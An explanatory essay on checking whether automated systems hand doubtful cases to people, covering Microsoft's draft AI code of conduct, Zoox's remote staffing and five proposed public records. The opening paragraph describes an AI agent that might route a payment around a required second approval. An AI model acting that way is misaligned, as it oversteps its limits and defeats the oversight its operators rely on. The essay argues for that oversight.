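Some companies have made commitments that go beyond the law. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models ("Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", THE Journal, September 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an AI agent that doesn't have the second person's approval required for a payment should report that it could not finish, rather than look for another way to send the money.

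Outsiders could check this promise more easily than anything about remote staff. Anyone with access to a model can give it a task it can't complete within the rules and see what it does. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development only from 2027. The code also covers only the model, not the service around it, so a hospital whose AI correctly gives up on a task still needs somebody to notice and take over.

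Zoox told Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves requests to another centre. This is a sensible plan for a surge because it reduces demand before the queue grows too long. However, Zoox did not specify in its letter how busy staff must be before it takes these steps, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept this commitment.

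### Five records

An operator who says its system fails to human is making five claims, and outsiders need a record to check each one: the system passes doubtful cases to a person, someone answers in time, the system keeps few cases it should have passed on, the service can keep working when part of it is missing, and all of this is still true after the latest update.

| Record | What it should contain | What California requires for driverless cars |
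|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | Requests sent, requests a person answered, and answers that changed the outcome | Reports of immobilizations, and of test drivers' takeovers after system failures |
| Waiting times | The average and the worst hour, from the machine's request to a person's answer | A 30-second limit, but only for emergency officials who contact the company |
| Audited misses | Cases the machine wrongly kept, from a random sample, with the size of the sample | Reports of collisions, which reveal only some misses |
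| Drill results | Waits and mistakes with the AI, the remote staff or the network switched off | A written description of what happens if the link fails |
| Change log | Each change to the software or the deferral threshold, with the tests that followed | Approval for seven kinds of change, such as a new area or new hours |

California therefore requires parts of these records but none in full. Neither the California State Assembly nor Inside Global Tech includes the number of requests to remote staff in its list of what companies must report.

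The records are much more useful together. Suppose a company's deferral rate halves in one month. The change log may show an update that month, but not whether it made the cars better or only made them defer less often. If audited misses stayed the same, the cars have probably improved. If misses rose, the cars are handling cases they should pass to a person. If waiting times had been climbing just before the update, the company may have raised the threshold because it was short of staff.

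The same five records would work for an emergency line or a hospital, and some places already keep some of them. The New Orleans 911 agency's board minutes include the share of calls that staff answer within 15 seconds. But Seattle stopped tracking the ambulances that its nurse line orders, so it could not produce a full record of waiting times.

Parts of these records should stay private. Recordings of emergency calls contain medical details, and a full description of a car's weaknesses could help an attacker. The operator could publish the totals and give the recordings to a regulator or an independent auditor. The auditor should choose which cases to review, because the operator could leave out the ones that make it look bad.

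The change log would probably take the least extra work of the five, since software companies already keep track of what they release. It would also record a kind of change that California's permit rules don't seem to cover. For example, after the blackout Waymo decided to have its cars request fewer confirmations at dark traffic lights, which doesn't appear to be one of the seven changes that need the DMV's approval.
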